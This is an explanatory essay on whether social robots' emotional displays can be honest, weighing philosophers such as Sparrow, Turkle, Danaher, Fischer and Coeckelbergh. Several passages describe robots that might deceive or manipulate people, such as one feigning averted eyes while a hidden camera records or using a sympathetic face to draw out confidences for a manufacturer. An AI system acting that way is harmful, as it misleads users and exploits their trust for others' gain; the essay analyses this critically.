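# Whether Robots' Expressed Emotions Can Be Honest: Predefined Displays and Reactions Generated in Real Time

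## What a robot's emotional display is and what honesty would require

Social robots interact with people through speech, gaze, gesture or facial expression. Many display emotions by smiling, drooping or changing colour at moments when a person might feel something. An emotional display is any signal of face, body, voice or light by which a robot appears to show an emotion, whether or not it has one. Philosophers and roboticists disagree about whether these displays can be honest.

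A person and a robot are looking at a picture. The person says it looks really cool and asks what the robot thinks. The robot answers, "The picture looks like a really beautiful painting to me", and smiles. Mishra, Verdonschot and colleagues (2023) use this exchange in *Real-time emotion generation in human-robot dialogue using large language models* to illustrate a system they built for Furhat, a robot head with an animated face. Their software sends the last two turns of the conversation to GPT-3.5, a large language model (a program trained on a vast body of text to continue a passage), and requests the robot's emotion as a number from 1 to 6. The number 1 means happy and makes the face smile. The request contains only the words of the conversation, not the picture.

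A person who smiles at a painting but secretly dislikes it has given a false smile. Whether the robot's smile is true or false could depend on whether the robot felt any pleasure, whether the software returned a 1, or whether a smile was a fitting response to someone who had just praised the picture. These tests can give different results. In one condition of their experiment, Mishra and colleagues deliberately reversed the faces, so that a prediction of "happy" produced a sad expression. If the robot feels nothing, both the smile and the sad face fail the test of felt pleasure, but only the sad face fails to match the software's output.

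### How robots make their displays

Some robotic faces have moving parts, but most are images on a screen. *Associations of Gaze and Facial Behaviors with Subjective Perceptions of Facial Expressions* (Fujii, Wu and Minato, 2026) describes Nikola, an android at the Japanese research institute RIKEN that has soft silicone skin over 35 air-driven actuators, 29 of which move its face. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, a review of robots that help people through social contact, found facial expressions in about a third of the publications it covered. Nearly all of these were animated faces or eyes on a screen, and only a few robots made expressions by moving physical parts.

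Designers often specify a robot's facial expressions with the Facial Action Coding System, which gives each visible facial movement a number. Furhat's smile in the picture game combines units 6 and 12, which raise the cheeks and pull up the corners of the lips. Its sad face combines units 1, 4 and 15, which move the brows and pull the lip corners down. Mishra and colleagues set every movement to its maximum so that players would notice it. The robot therefore gave the same full smile for everything that counted as happy.

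Posture and movement can also express emotion. *An Emotion Recognition Method for Humanoid Robot Body Movements* describes a design in which Pepper, a humanoid robot, shows happiness with a straight trunk, a head tilted back, outstretched arms and large, fast movements, and sadness with a bowed trunk, a lowered head and slow movements. *ELEGNT* (2025), a design study of a robot that does not look like a person, proposes light, bouncy motion for happiness and sudden, jerky motion for fear. It also states that robots do not experience emotions as humans do. Among 105 studies of robots with children, *Affective Computing Approaches in Child–Robot Interaction* found gesture, posture or head and arm movement in 78%, a face, screen or coloured lights in 62%, and speech in about half. Designers often combine these channels, but this does not always make the emotion clearer. *EmoACT* (2025), which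 proposes a framework for giving artificial agents emotions, warns that combining channels can even obscure the emotion.

### Categories and scales

Before a robot can show an emotion, its software needs a way to represent it. The simpler way is a short list. Rawal and Stock-Homburg (2021), in *Facial emotion expressions in human-robot interaction*, found that most systems for recognising human expressions use the same six basic categories: happiness, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise, sometimes with a neutral face added. Robots' own expressions mostly come from similar lists. The picture game used such a list, with neutral in place of disgust.

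The other way is to place an emotion on scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, arousal from calm to excited, and dominance from powerless to in control. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) traces the three to work from the 1950s in which people rated words on scales between opposites, and a few dimensions accounted for most of the variation in their ratings. Each emotion is then a point on the three scales. *Dimensional Distribution Emotion State* (2026) gives contentment the coordinates 0.75, 0.22 and 0.564, and sadness −0.896, −0.424 and −0.672, which makes sadness very unpleasant, rather low in energy and low in control. Dominance separates emotions that the other two scales leave close together. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and agitated, but an angry person feels more in control. Robot builders adapt the scheme freely, and Kismet, an early expressive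 robot head, had "stance" as its third dimension.

Nikola combines the two codings. It stores 676 expressions in 76 categories, and each expression has its own valence and arousal. During a conversation, a language model proposes some categories, a gaze direction, and a target valence v and arousal a. Among the stored expressions that fit, the software picks the one with the smallest value of (vᵢ − v)² + (aᵢ − a)², where vᵢ and aᵢ are the stored expression's valence and arousal. Suppose the target is (0.6, 0.2) and two smiles are available, a broad one at (0.8, 0.5) and a mild one at (0.5, 0.1). The broad smile scores 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 and the mild one scores 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, so Nikola shows the mild smile.

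Finer scales of expression matter for honesty because a robot with only a full-strength smile cannot show slight pleasure, even if something inside it corresponds to slight pleasure. But a finer scale does not by itself connect the face to anything inside the robot. Fujii and colleagues had another language model estimate the values of Nikola's stored expressions from photographs of its face, so the numbers describe how each expression looks.

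### What sets a display off

In *Artificial Emotional Intelligence in Socially Assistive Robots for Older Adults*, Abdollahi, Mahoor and colleagues (2022) list what a robot's "feelings" (their quotation marks) can be based on. One basis is a script, in which a psychologist writes a story for the robot to tell and marks where it should look sad. Another is a reaction to the user. Their own robot, Ryan, a companion for older people, smiles when the user smiles. Its camera takes ten images a second, and a classifier scores each face as −1, 0 or +1. The software averages the last thirty scores, which cover about three seconds, giving the newest the most weight. If the result exceeds 0.1, it treats the user as positive and Ryan smiles.

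A display can also follow a variable inside the robot, such as a mood value that falls when someone insults the robot. That variable is an internal state, meaning any condition inside the robot that influences its behaviour. Other examples are a battery level and a pattern of activity in a language model. An internal state need not be a feeling, which is an emotion that is consciously experienced.

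Real systems mix these sources. In Nikola's software, a language model uses the conversation to estimate two pairs of valence and arousal values, one for the robot's "internal" affect and one for the affect it should show. The robot can therefore show an emotion that differs from the state its software records, much as a polite person might.

Apart from their source, emotional displays differ in when they are determined. A designer fixes the form of a predefined display beforehand, and the robot plays it when a rule or script calls for it. Software chooses or composes a real-time generated display during the interaction. The two categories overlap, since many real-time systems select or blend predefined displays. For example, the language model chose Furhat's smile during the interaction, but the smile's shape was fixed beforehand. *Creating Expressive Social Robots That Convey Symbolic and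 Spontaneous Communication* (Fernández-Rodicio, Castro-González and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that takes gestures from a ready-made library and changes their speed and size according to the robot's mood.

Other systems compose the form as well. In *Xpress*, Antony, Stiber and Huang (2025) had the language model GPT-4 write the code that moves an animated face, and obtained 245 different expressions for twelve children's stories. Each story of about 500 words took about seven minutes to process, so they generated the faces in advance and played them back in time with the narration. These faces fit neither definition well, because no designer drew them but nothing a listener did could change them. The same system also composes faces during conversations.

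### Deception, intended and unintended

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* quotes and then criticises a dictionary definition of deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. By this definition, people can deceive by accident. If Steffi announces a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul comes away expecting a talk on C. S. Lewis, she has deceived him without wanting to. Many philosophers prefer to say that she misled him, and keep "deceive" for cases where the false belief is intended. Others accept that deception can be inadvertent.

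The broader usage is more practical for robots, because people dispute whether a robot has intentions at all. Van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020) adopt it in *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, a study of older adults and a robot that shows emotion. In this usage, deception means inducing a false belief. It is unintentional when a feature of the deceiver raises false expectations that nobody foresaw, and intentional when the deceiver knows the feature will raise them. With a robot, the relevant knowledge is usually that of its designers or the people who deploy it.

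A person can deceive without stating anything, for example by posting a smiling emoticon about news they are unhappy about, and a robot's smile could deceive in the same way. But deception occurs only if someone comes to believe something false, whatever the designer intended, so showing that a given smile deceives requires evidence about viewers. Showing that it deceives also doesn't establish that anyone has done wrong. Van Maris and colleagues give the example of the placebo, a deception that can benefit the person deceived.

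John Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, offers a definition specific to robots. A robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates the expectations people normally attach to such signals, and this serves some ulterior end, either the robot's own or that of a third party such as the manufacturer. He then sorts the cases by what the signal is about:

- **External state deception** concerns the world outside the robot. A diagnostic robot gives a patient a misleading impression of their health in order to tempt them into unnecessary treatment.
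- **Superficial state deception** suggests a capacity or internal state that the robot lacks. A robot appears to look at someone, but its eyes cannot see.
- **Hidden state deception** conceals a capacity or internal state that the robot has. A robot turns its eyes away while a concealed camera goes on recording.

Writers often group superficial and hidden state deception together as "dishonest anthropomorphism", human-like design that leads people to wrong expectations about what a machine is or does. Danaher objects that a robot can do either without the other, and a survey of 498 people, *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024), found that the public also judges them differently. Furhat's smile at the picture may be superficial state deception, since it may suggest an enjoyment that is not there. It might also be hidden state deception if its purpose were to keep people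 at ease while the robot collected data on them. Danaher doubts that most of what is called superficial state deception is deception at all.

### Three questions for any display

Much of the dispute becomes easier to handle when three questions stay apart.

- Does the display depend on some internal state?
- Do viewers read that state from it correctly?
- Does it suggest more than is there?

Every emotional display depends on something in the robot's software, even if only the command that triggers it. A "happiness" variable that only moves the mouth adds little to that command. The dependence is more informative when changing an internal state would change the display and that state also affects the robot's other behavior.

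A battery light does well on all three counts. It turns red because the charge is low, and the same low charge will soon stop the robot. Most people read it correctly, though someone new to the machine might think it signals a fault or a recording in progress. Hardly anyone thinks that the robot is suffering. If the robot instead signals low charge with drooping eyelids and a yawn, the display still depends on the charge just as well, but a viewer may now think that the robot feels tired.

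A scripted smile is different. Suppose a storytelling robot smiles whenever it reaches the line where the lost dog comes home. The text triggers the smile, which would appear even if the robot were about to shut down. Viewers may all recognise it as a happy face, which shows that the designer drew it well, but the robot has no happiness for them to recognise. Whether the smile suggests an emotion the robot lacks depends on the audience. An adult may take it as part of the performance, like an actor's smile, while a small child may think the robot is glad about the dog.

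People who disagree about robot emotion often agree on these facts but disagree about which of them determines whether a display is honest. One view is that a display of emotion with no feeling behind it is deceptive, however well it works. A second is that emotional expression is part of a social exchange and should be judged by how well it helps the parties coordinate, so no inner feeling has to match it. A third is that a display is honest when it reports a real state of the machine, whether or not the machine feels it, and people can understand it as a report of that state.

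## The case that a display with no feeling behind it deceives

In the early 2000s Sony sold a robot dog called AIBO that could express six "emotions": happiness, anger, fear, sadness, surprise and dislike. It expressed them by wagging its tail, moving its body and changing the colour and shape of its eyes. Promotional material described it as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002) that AIBO had only mechanisms for imitating emotion, and that people could gain much from its affection only by deluding themselves about it.

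Other writers have since made related objections to care robots and companion toys. Put together, their argument has four steps:

1. Among people and animals, an emotional display normally signals a feeling.
2. The robot has no feelings.
3. Its display still invites a belief or a response that only a feeling would warrant, such as the belief that it is fond of its owner, or an urge to comfort it.
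4. Someone profits from that belief or response, usually the company that sells the robot or the institution that uses it.

The first three steps support the charge of deception, and the fourth adds a charge of exploitation. No author relies on all four equally, so an objection that defeats one version of the argument may not defeat another.

### Which step each author relies on

Sparrow's argument rests mainly on the robot's lack of feeling. He holds that companionship means sharing experiences, and a robot has none to share. He argues that owners could love AIBO as they might love a real dog only if they believed that it loved them back and that its frolicking showed real happiness. Most owners would deny believing this, but Sparrow answers that if they do love it that way, they must hold the mistaken belief subconsciously. This is a claim about people's minds, and the study of older adults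 by van Maris and colleagues is one attempt to investigate it. Sparrow thinks people have only a weak duty to see the world accurately, and he treats an owner's failure to do so as more foolish than unethical. He is harsher on designers and manufacturers who encourage it.

*In the hands of machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) explains why a pleasant illusion should count as a harm. The paper borrows Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that gives its user convincing but illusory experiences of a better life. Most people would refuse to live in it because they want to have friends, not merely to believe they have them. Similarly, a nursing-home resident who wrongly thinks a robot loves her may be happier, but she does not have what she wanted. Drawing on Kant, the Sparrows add that deceiving her for her own good violates the duty to respect her as an end in herself.

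The comparison with Nozick's machine works less well for a resident who enjoys the robot, knows what it is and still sees her friends. The Sparrows allow for this case and liken her enjoyment to an interesting view from the window, which is better than no view but a poor substitute for company.

They also expected managers to cut costs by replacing staff with robots, whatever the designers intended. Staffing took 75–80% of operating costs in Australian high-care homes. Some residents' only regular human contact is with the people who wash them or clean their rooms.

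Both works accept that the argument would no longer apply if robots came to have real emotions, which Sparrow and Sparrow think is highly unlikely. Caring for someone can mean taking their hand or shedding tears for them, and Sparrow and Sparrow argue that tears are an appropriate response only from a creature that shares human frailty and understands mortality. Their objection would clearly apply to a robot that sheds tears on cue.

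Sherry Turkle, who has studied people's relationships with computers since the 1970s, starts from how people respond to a machine rather than what they believe about it. *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* (Turkle, 2007) uses the term "relational artifacts" for computational objects designed to engage people in a relationship. These objects push what she calls "Darwinian buttons" by making eye contact, following a person around the room and gesturing in acknowledgement. Humans evolved in surroundings where they never had to tell real relationships from simulated ones, so these signals work on them even when a machine produces them. People begin to care for the object, and then they want it to care for them.

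Turkle told one such story in both the London Review of Books (2006) and Edge's *What Is Your Dangerous Idea?* (2006). A woman in a nursing home outside Boston, sad because her son had broken off their relationship, stroked Paro, a robot seal, and said to it, "Yes, you're sad, aren't you." Turkle thinks the woman was trying to comfort herself. Nothing in the story shows that she held a false belief about the seal, since people also talk to photographs and gravestones. Turkle's objection still applies, because she holds that a relationship depends on what both parties feel, and Paro feels nothing. But that is an objection to an empty relationship, and it concerns deception only if the woman believed that Paro was sad.

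Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that people are deceived if they believe a robot has emotions and cares about them, but that this deception is wrong only when it harms individuals or society. They accept that show robots can be harmless fun and that Paro can improve people's well-being. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argues that a system that pretends to care is deceptive and therefore problematic, unless a large enough benefit outweighs the deception. These positions are easier to defend than Sparrow's, but they require evidence of harm or benefit for each kind of robot.

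### Who the deceiver is

These arguments do not depend on the robot intending anything. Sharkey and Sharkey use the broad sense of deception, which includes unintended cases. The edible viceroy butterfly, for example, keeps birds away because its markings match those of the inedible monarch. Their human example is doll therapy, in which some people with dementia believe that an ordinary baby doll, made as a children's toy, is a real baby. They try to feed it, and some give up their own bed so that it can sleep well.

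Sharkey and Sharkey do not hold the robot responsible for deception, because it can do only what people have programmed or trained it to do. In one study they cite, robots were said to have deceived an observer about their route, but a programmer had written the deceptive behaviour by hand. They hold developers, programmers and sellers partly responsible for a harmful deception that these people should have foreseen, even if they did not. A firm that builds a robot pet to amuse children, for example, should consider whether some of them will think it is alive. Responsibility is easier to assign when the advertising is misleading, as with Cozmo, a toy robot whose marketing credited it with "real emotions".

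Users contribute as well. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) distinguishes anthropomimesis, the human-likeness that designers build into a robot, from anthropomorphism, the human-likeness that people perceive in it. Designers are responsible for anthropomimesis and perceivers for anthropomorphism. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that perceivers have much choice, because a robot that seems to need care is hard to resist.

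### Dishonest anthropomorphism

A related argument comes from *Averting Robot Eyes* (Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues, 2017), which examined the privacy harms of home robots and proposed "honest anthropomorphism" as a design principle. Wendy Grossman's *Block that metaphor* (2018) summarises the problems behind the proposal. A robot that moves around a home can gather a lot of data. It may have abilities that its owners do not know to guard against, such as thermal sensors that can see through walls. It can also exploit the expectations people have of one another to get them to reveal more than they otherwise would.

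Leong and Selinger (2019), in *Robot Eyes Wide Shut*, built on this principle by classifying the ways a design can violate it and the harms that follow. They aimed to help engineers and regulators protect consumers, and drew on boundary management theory, which is about how people control others' access to them, and on philosophical work about prediction and perception.

People decide how much to reveal partly by watching the listener's face. A sympathetic robot face can encourage them to confide as they would in a friend, while the software stores what they say and may detect small involuntary reactions that they assume nobody notices. This version of the argument depends little on the missing feeling, since a robot that truly liked its owner could still pass her secrets to the manufacturer. The problem is that someone gains from a misleading signal. Grossman reports a suggestion that the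 debate should therefore focus on abuse instead of dishonesty, since laws against unfair and deceptive practices already exist.

### The harms alleged

One alleged harm is misplaced trust. If a robot seems to understand people, they may rely on it for decisions it cannot make. Sharkey and Sharkey imagine a robot minding a child who picks up a pair of scissors. The robot would have to tell whether the child was working on a craft project or about to poke the scissors into a toaster, and a kindly expression is not evidence that it can.

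People may also become attached to a robot that cannot return the attachment. Turkle gave Furbies, furry toys that seem to learn English, to 30 schoolchildren. When the toys began to break, most of the children refused a replacement and wanted their own Furby "cured". Sharkey and Sharkey worry that an older person attached to a robot might neglect friends, or that relatives might visit less because they think the robot is meeting the person's need for company. In that last case, the relatives hold the false belief, and the older person may understand the robot correctly.

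Attachment to a robot can also make people easier to manipulate. A company could use that attachment to sell its products, and a child might confide in an internet-connected toy without knowing where the information goes.

The fourth harm is weaker social judgement. Children who spend a lot of time with a companion that always agrees and puts up with selfishness may get less practice at the give and take of friendship. Turkle was also unsettled by how little some children cared whether a thing was alive. When she asked the children whether people should be told if a robot replaced a live Galapagos turtle on display, several said not really. *Social robot deception and the culture of trust* (2021) argues that such long-term effects deserve more attention because human cooperation depends on trust.

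The evidence for the most serious of these claims is indirect. Sharkey and Sharkey call the risks to children speculative, since nobody could ethically raise children with only robots for company. They rely on reports on Romanian orphanages and on Harry Harlow's experiments of the 1950s, in which infant monkeys grew up with artificial mothers of wire or cloth. Both show that infants suffer badly without a living carer. That is a reason not to replace carers with robots, but we can infer little from it about whether a robot's smile harms a child who has attentive parents.

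Children and people with dementia are the central cases because they are the most likely to hold the false belief. A young child is still learning what is alive, and a person with dementia may forget that the seal is a machine. Other people also often choose the robot for them. But the view is hardest to accept in the case of dementia, since the belief that Sparrow condemns may relieve distress. Sparrow and Sparrow propose to settle whether robots belong in aged care by asking older people, after giving them full information and time to deliberate, but someone with advanced dementia may be unable to take part.

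### Actors and dolls

One objection to this argument is that nobody calls it deception when an actor weeps without grief, so a robot's display shouldn't count as deception either. The usual reply is that the actor's audience knows it is watching a performance. Sharkey and Sharkey accept that this is also true of people who know something about robotics, who can enjoy a robot's illusion as they would a magic show while looking for how it works. They think it is much less likely to be true of very young children or older people with cognitive limitations. With this reply, the argument that the display deceives applies only to some audiences.

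Dolls are a harder comparison, since small children do treat them as living. Turkle replies that a child has to imagine the wishes of a passive doll or teddy bear, while a robot doll that cries inconsolably or calls out "Hug me!" already displays them. She illustrates the change with Deborah, a 13-year-old who in the early 1980s spoke of putting "a piece of your mind into the computer's mind". Twenty years later, 11-year-old Fara played with the MIT robot Cog and said it was "kind of like another person, like a baby".

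The difference is real but one of degree. In doll therapy, even a motionless doll can lead a vulnerable person to a completely false belief. Sparrow saw no new ethical issue in going from an ordinary doll to My Real Baby, an interactive doll with 15 "emotional states". He thought a robot dog was an acceptable gift as entertainment, like a television or a spinning top, but he objected when people offered a machine as a friend.

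### Users who know it is a machine

Hardly anyone mistakes the robot seal Paro for a real one, but Sharkey and Sharkey argue that someone can know it is a machine and still falsely believe that it is fond of them. They are replying to Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, who conclude that Paro involves no deception because it can comfort people without anyone intending them to think it is a live animal.

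People can also know that a robot has no feelings and still respond as if it did. The Christian Science Monitor, in *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?*, interviewed an AIBO owner who decided not to sell her robot when a buyer arrived with $850. She said that she realised "intellectually" that such robots have no feelings, but she still felt protective and guilty. Turkle and her colleagues tried to make this lack of feeling clear to 30 children aged 5 to 13 who had met the robot Cog. Its main developer spent about half an hour showing each child how Cog tracked eyes and copied movements, until it appeared as a long list of instructions on a screen. Within minutes the children were again treating Cog as a playmate and competing for its attention.

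This shows that an explanation may not stop the response, but not that the children still held a false belief. They had learned how Cog worked, which is different from learning that nothing built that way can feel. Some may also have just gone back to a game they enjoyed. Turkle notes that seeing a scan of someone's brain does not stop anyone from relating to that person.

The philosopher Matthias Scheutz has suggested a law requiring robots to keep reminding users that they are machines without emotions. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that reminders would prevent attachment and worry that they might spoil the comfort some people get from a therapeutic robot. If reminders did spoil the comfort, that would support Sparrow's claim that it rests on a delusion. If people stayed just as comforted with the facts fully in mind, their comfort would not depend on a false belief, and it would be hard to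 call the robot's display deceptive.

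## The case that emotional expression is a social act, not a report

Some human emotional displays do not seem to report a feeling. When a shop clerk tells a customer "I'm sorry, the almond chocolate has run out", the clerk probably feels very little, and the customer knows this but would not call the clerk a liar. The apology acknowledges the customer's disappointment, and leaving it out might seem rude. The charge that robots' displays are deceptive assumes that they report feelings. If a robot's display serves the same purpose as the clerk's apology, a missing feeling does not make it false.

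J. L. Austin's *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the classic philosophical account of this kind of speech, calls utterances "performative" when they do something instead of describing something, as when a bridge player says "I double". "I apologize" is another example. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, point out that an apology can be sincere or insincere but cannot be accurate or inaccurate. A report can be inaccurate, so a robot's lack of the feeling it displays matters more if the display is a report.

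Some expressions of regret are harder to classify. In lecture notes on Austin, Holton (2005) lists "I apologize", "I'm sorry" and "I feel awful about it" as a problem. "I apologize" performs an apology, "I feel awful about it" seems to describe the speaker's feelings, and "I'm sorry" can do either. A robot that says "I feel awful about it" and feels nothing has said something false, even if the occasion calls for politeness. When a robot's face droops without words, viewers have to judge from the situation whether the robot is acknowledging their bad luck or reporting sadness.

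### Displays that a situation calls for

In *Emotion Expression in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Fischer, Jung and colleagues (2019) apply this idea to robots. They argue that people often show emotion because a particular point in an activity requires it, whatever they feel. They cite a study of bowlers, who smiled only when they turned to face their teammates, not when they made a hit. They also cite a study of storytelling that measured skin conductance, facial muscle activity and heartbeat. Listeners and tellers used similar numbers and types of facial gestures, but their arousal peaked at different times. Tellers were most aroused near the climax, and listeners when they could not tell whether the story called for a positive or a negative response.

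The bowling study is weak evidence because a bowler who is pleased and wants his teammates to know it would also wait to smile until they could see his face, so the smile could still be a report. The storytelling study is better evidence because it compares the display with arousal in the body. But arousal is only one part of emotion, and a listener's expression could still be a report of what they think of the story.

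Conversation suffers without emotional displays, whatever those displays report. In *Why Collaborative Robots Must Be Social (and even Emotional) Actors*, Fischer describes an experiment in which researchers distracted people listening to a story. The listeners reacted at the wrong moment or with too little involvement, and independent coders rated the tellers' stories as worse. Fischer concludes that a robot announcing late trains or missing goods should show signs of empathy, because people notice when those signs are absent.

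She considers it misleading at best for a robot to drive around in a "happy" or "sad" state that no activity calls for, though she accepts that cheerful signals may do people some good. Her argument therefore covers the station robot's regret about a late train, but not a toy that sits in a corner looking lonely.

### The review and the two studies

Fischer and colleagues reviewed full papers from the main conference on human-robot interaction between 2006 and 2017. Of the 53 that dealt with emotion, 27 focused on robots' own expressions. In 24 of those 27, the researchers assumed that the form of an expression determines how people interpret it. Nine tested whether people could name the intended emotion. Eleven assumed to some degree that a robot's expressions reflect its internal state, and only two treated the situation as an important driver of expression. (The paper gives the nine and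 the eleven as 24% and 29%, but they are 33% and 41% of 27.) The review shows what one research community assumed, but it doesn't show that those assumptions were wrong. The paper's own two studies were meant to supply evidence for the alternative, that emotional expression is a social act.

The first study tested whether a display's effect depends on when it occurs in an interaction. It drew on an analysis of 332 human greetings, in which neutral ones lasted about 0.2 seconds and affectionate ones two to four times as long. Each of 36 participants met two small Keepon robots, first John and then Jim. An operator controlled the robots remotely as they turned, bowed and introduced themselves. To express warmth, the final syllables of one robot's greeting were lengthened to about 0.32 seconds, instead of 0.17. Some participants heard the longer greeting from John and others from Jim.

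The long greeting made no significant difference to ratings of John, who always spoke first. For Jim, it raised politeness from 3.92 to 5.32 on a seven-point scale, friendliness from 4.31 to 5.36, and willingness to talk to the robot again from 3.23 to 4.77. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the novelty of meeting John may have hidden the effect of his greeting. Alternatively, warmth may have suited Jim because he had witnessed the first exchange, and several participants did answer him with something like "still fine".

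A simpler explanation is that Jim may have seemed warm by contrast, because everyone who heard Jim's long greeting had just heard John's short one. The researchers analysed the robots separately and reported no test of whether the effect was larger for Jim than for John. Even a clear effect of position would not settle whether a display is an act or a report, since an honest report can also be welcome at one moment and odd at another.

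In the second study, an online survey about bad news, 372 people chose one of four chocolates for an imaginary year's supply and then watched a video in which a robot told them that their choice was unavailable. In one version, the robot blamed a technical problem and told them to choose again. The other version added "Oh, I'm really sorry", "unfortunately", "I'm afraid" and a final "sorry!" Of the participants, 196 were native speakers of German, 55 of English and 40 of Danish. The other 81 had different first languages and received an English version.

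Across the whole sample, the expressions of regret made the robot seem friendlier, warmer, more polite and more engaging, but did not affect how formal or professional it seemed. The language groups differed in their ratings of warmth, engagement, formality and professionalism, but not friendliness or politeness. The Danes differed from each of the other groups on formality. Fischer and colleagues had noticed that Danish shop assistants tend to just say they don't have something, whereas Germans would express sympathy. They conclude that emotional wording makes the situation seem formal to Danes but not to the other groups.

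This conclusion holds only if the wording changed the Danes' formality ratings more than other people's, and the paper reports no test of that interaction. An overall difference between Danish and German ratings could also come from the translation, the synthetic voice or the way people in each country use rating scales. The evidence that expressions of regret make a robot seem friendlier is much stronger than the evidence about Danes.

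### What cultural differences can prove

Fischer and colleagues conclude more broadly from the survey that emotional expression is a matter of convention. If it were based on expressing emotional states, they argue, "then no culture differences could be expected", but cultures do differ.

Even if the survey had shown a clear cultural difference, the inference would not hold. People could share a feeling but follow different rules about showing it. Suppose Danish and German clerks feel the same slight regret about the chocolate, but Danish custom keeps such feelings out of shop talk. Their displays would differ, but a Danish clerk who did show regret could still be reporting a real feeling. The clerks might also differ in how much regret they feel. And an expression that follows a convention can still be a report, just as Danes and Germans use different words to report that it is raining.

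Cultural differences do count against the idea that displays are automatic readouts of feeling that custom cannot change. A better test of whether a display is a report would be to tell people that the feeling was missing and see whether they object. A customer who learned that the clerk felt no sorrow about the chocolate probably wouldn't mind, but a widow who learned that a close friend had felt nothing while offering condolences would probably feel cheated, even if the friend had used the same words. If so, the clerk is a good model for a robot in a station or shop, but a poor one for a robot sold as a companion.

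### Coeckelbergh on appearance and appropriateness

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, also wants to judge displays by their social setting, but he argues for this by questioning the demand for authenticity. In *Are emotional robots deceptive?* he divides the charge of deception into three claims: that emotional robots intend to deceive, that their emotions are not real, and that they pretend to be a kind of entity they are not. He rejects the first claim because current robots have no intentions, and their designers usually want to help people communicate with the robot, not to trick them. He agrees with Sparrow and Sparrow that using robots to reduce human contact in elderly care is a moral problem, but he does not think the problem lies in the robot's intentions.

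Critics who object that robots lack real emotions might mean emotions that arise in a living body or that express an inner self. Coeckelbergh replies that people already accept emotional engagement with artificial characters in films and games. He argues that the idea that emotions should express an inner self is a modern Romantic belief, which the ancient Greeks lacked and some Eastern traditions reject.

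Coeckelbergh disputes the claim about pretence by drawing on phenomenology, the philosophical study of how things appear in experience. In this tradition, nobody sees reality from outside every point of view. A robot may appear as a machine in a laboratory and as a companion at home, and Coeckelbergh sees no obvious reason to give priority to the laboratory appearance. He also considers it paternalistic for philosophers to tell a contented user that her experience is an illusion.

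He suggests that emotional responses should therefore be appropriate rather than authentic. People and robots would have to learn what is appropriate in each setting, and a friendly face might be enough for a service robot. He describes this as speculation more than a conclusion from his argument.

The argument about appearances doesn't account well for expectations that can fail. Someone who sees a robot as a companion may expect it to keep her secrets or notice that she is ill, but whether it does depends on how it works, not on how it appears to her. The recency of the ideal of authenticity is also a weak objection to it, since many good moral ideas are recent. And judging expressions by whether they are appropriate may still require authenticity. Most people today think a declaration of love is appropriate only if the speaker means it, so a robot's declaration could fail Coeckelbergh's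 own test. He nearly admits this when he advises today's designers to avoid robots that provoke the charge of deception, at least if they want people to trust them.

### Danaher on behaviour as evidence

Danaher's defence assumes that a robot's display can signal an inner state, a premise that Fischer's argument does not depend on. Danaher argues that consistent behaviour can justify people in believing the signal, and he calls this position "ethical behaviourism". This position concerns what counts as good evidence when people decide how to treat a robot, and it leaves open what emotions are.

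Danaher knows that he loves his partner because he feels it, but she cannot inspect his feelings and has to judge them from his behaviour. He argues that the lack of a biological brain should not be decisive against a robot. Some people with hydrocephalus lack much of the usual brain tissue but still behave much like anyone else, and nobody dismisses their expressions of feeling. He concludes that if a robot consistently acts as if it cares about someone, that person should, other things being equal, respond as if the care were genuine. On this view, what critics call superficial state deception is usually not deception, let alone a serious wrong.

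The standard is demanding because the behaviour has to be consistent and complete. Painted eyes do not justify believing that a robot can see. That belief would have more support if the robot's gaze followed people round the room and it could describe what they were wearing. A robot that shows affection on some occasions and acts against its user's interests on others may be a false friend. Most of the displays described so far fall well short of the standard. Furhat's smile at a picture and a storyteller's smile at the return of a lost dog, for example, are not part of a full pattern of caring behaviour. Danaher would call such affection incomplete rather than false, but a viewer who concludes from the smile that the robot is fond of her still believes more than the evidence supports.

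Engineers can also read a machine's program, so its behaviour is not the only evidence about it. If a script triggers the smile at a certain line of the story, the smile is poor evidence of gladness, just as tears are poor evidence of grief in someone chopping onions. In *Reasons to Respond to AI Emotional Expressions*, Díaz and Blatter report a related criticism of behavioural tests for consciousness, which is that designers build much AI precisely to imitate human behaviour, though it works differently from humans. Danaher is right that nobody can observe another's feelings directly, but that doesn't mean behaviour should outweigh knowledge of what produced it.

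According to Danaher, Damiano and Dumouchel argue in *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution* (2018) that emotional cues help people and robots coordinate, and that a cue is true or false only according to how well it does so. Their view is close to Fischer's. Danaher instead holds that a belief about a robot's emotion can be correct or incorrect. The station robot's apology might therefore satisfy Fischer because it is polite, without giving Danaher a reason to think the robot is sorry.

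### What an apology commits the speaker to

Austin's theory defends an unfelt apology less well than the comparison with the clerk suggests. He thought some procedures require the people who use them to have certain feelings or intentions. According to EBSCO's summary of his book, *How to Do Things with Words by John Langshaw Austin*, an act that breaks this condition succeeds but is defective, because it "abuses" the procedure. A person who promises to come with no intention of coming has still made a promise, but in bad faith. So if a display is an act, it can't be called false, but it can still be called insincere.

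An apology also concerns the future. Magnus and colleagues use the philosopher Nick Smith's idea of a "categorical apology", the weightiest kind, in which the speaker accepts responsibility, feels appropriate emotions such as guilt, and undertakes not to repeat the wrong. The rote apology, such as a recorded message to callers on hold, is at the other extreme. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) also count human operators who say "Sorry for the delay" because it is in their script. Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots can make only rote apologies, however elaborate the wording. A chatbot has no intentions, so it cannot commit itself to anything. It may also keep no record of the conversation, and it often apologises just because a user complains, even if it made no mistake.

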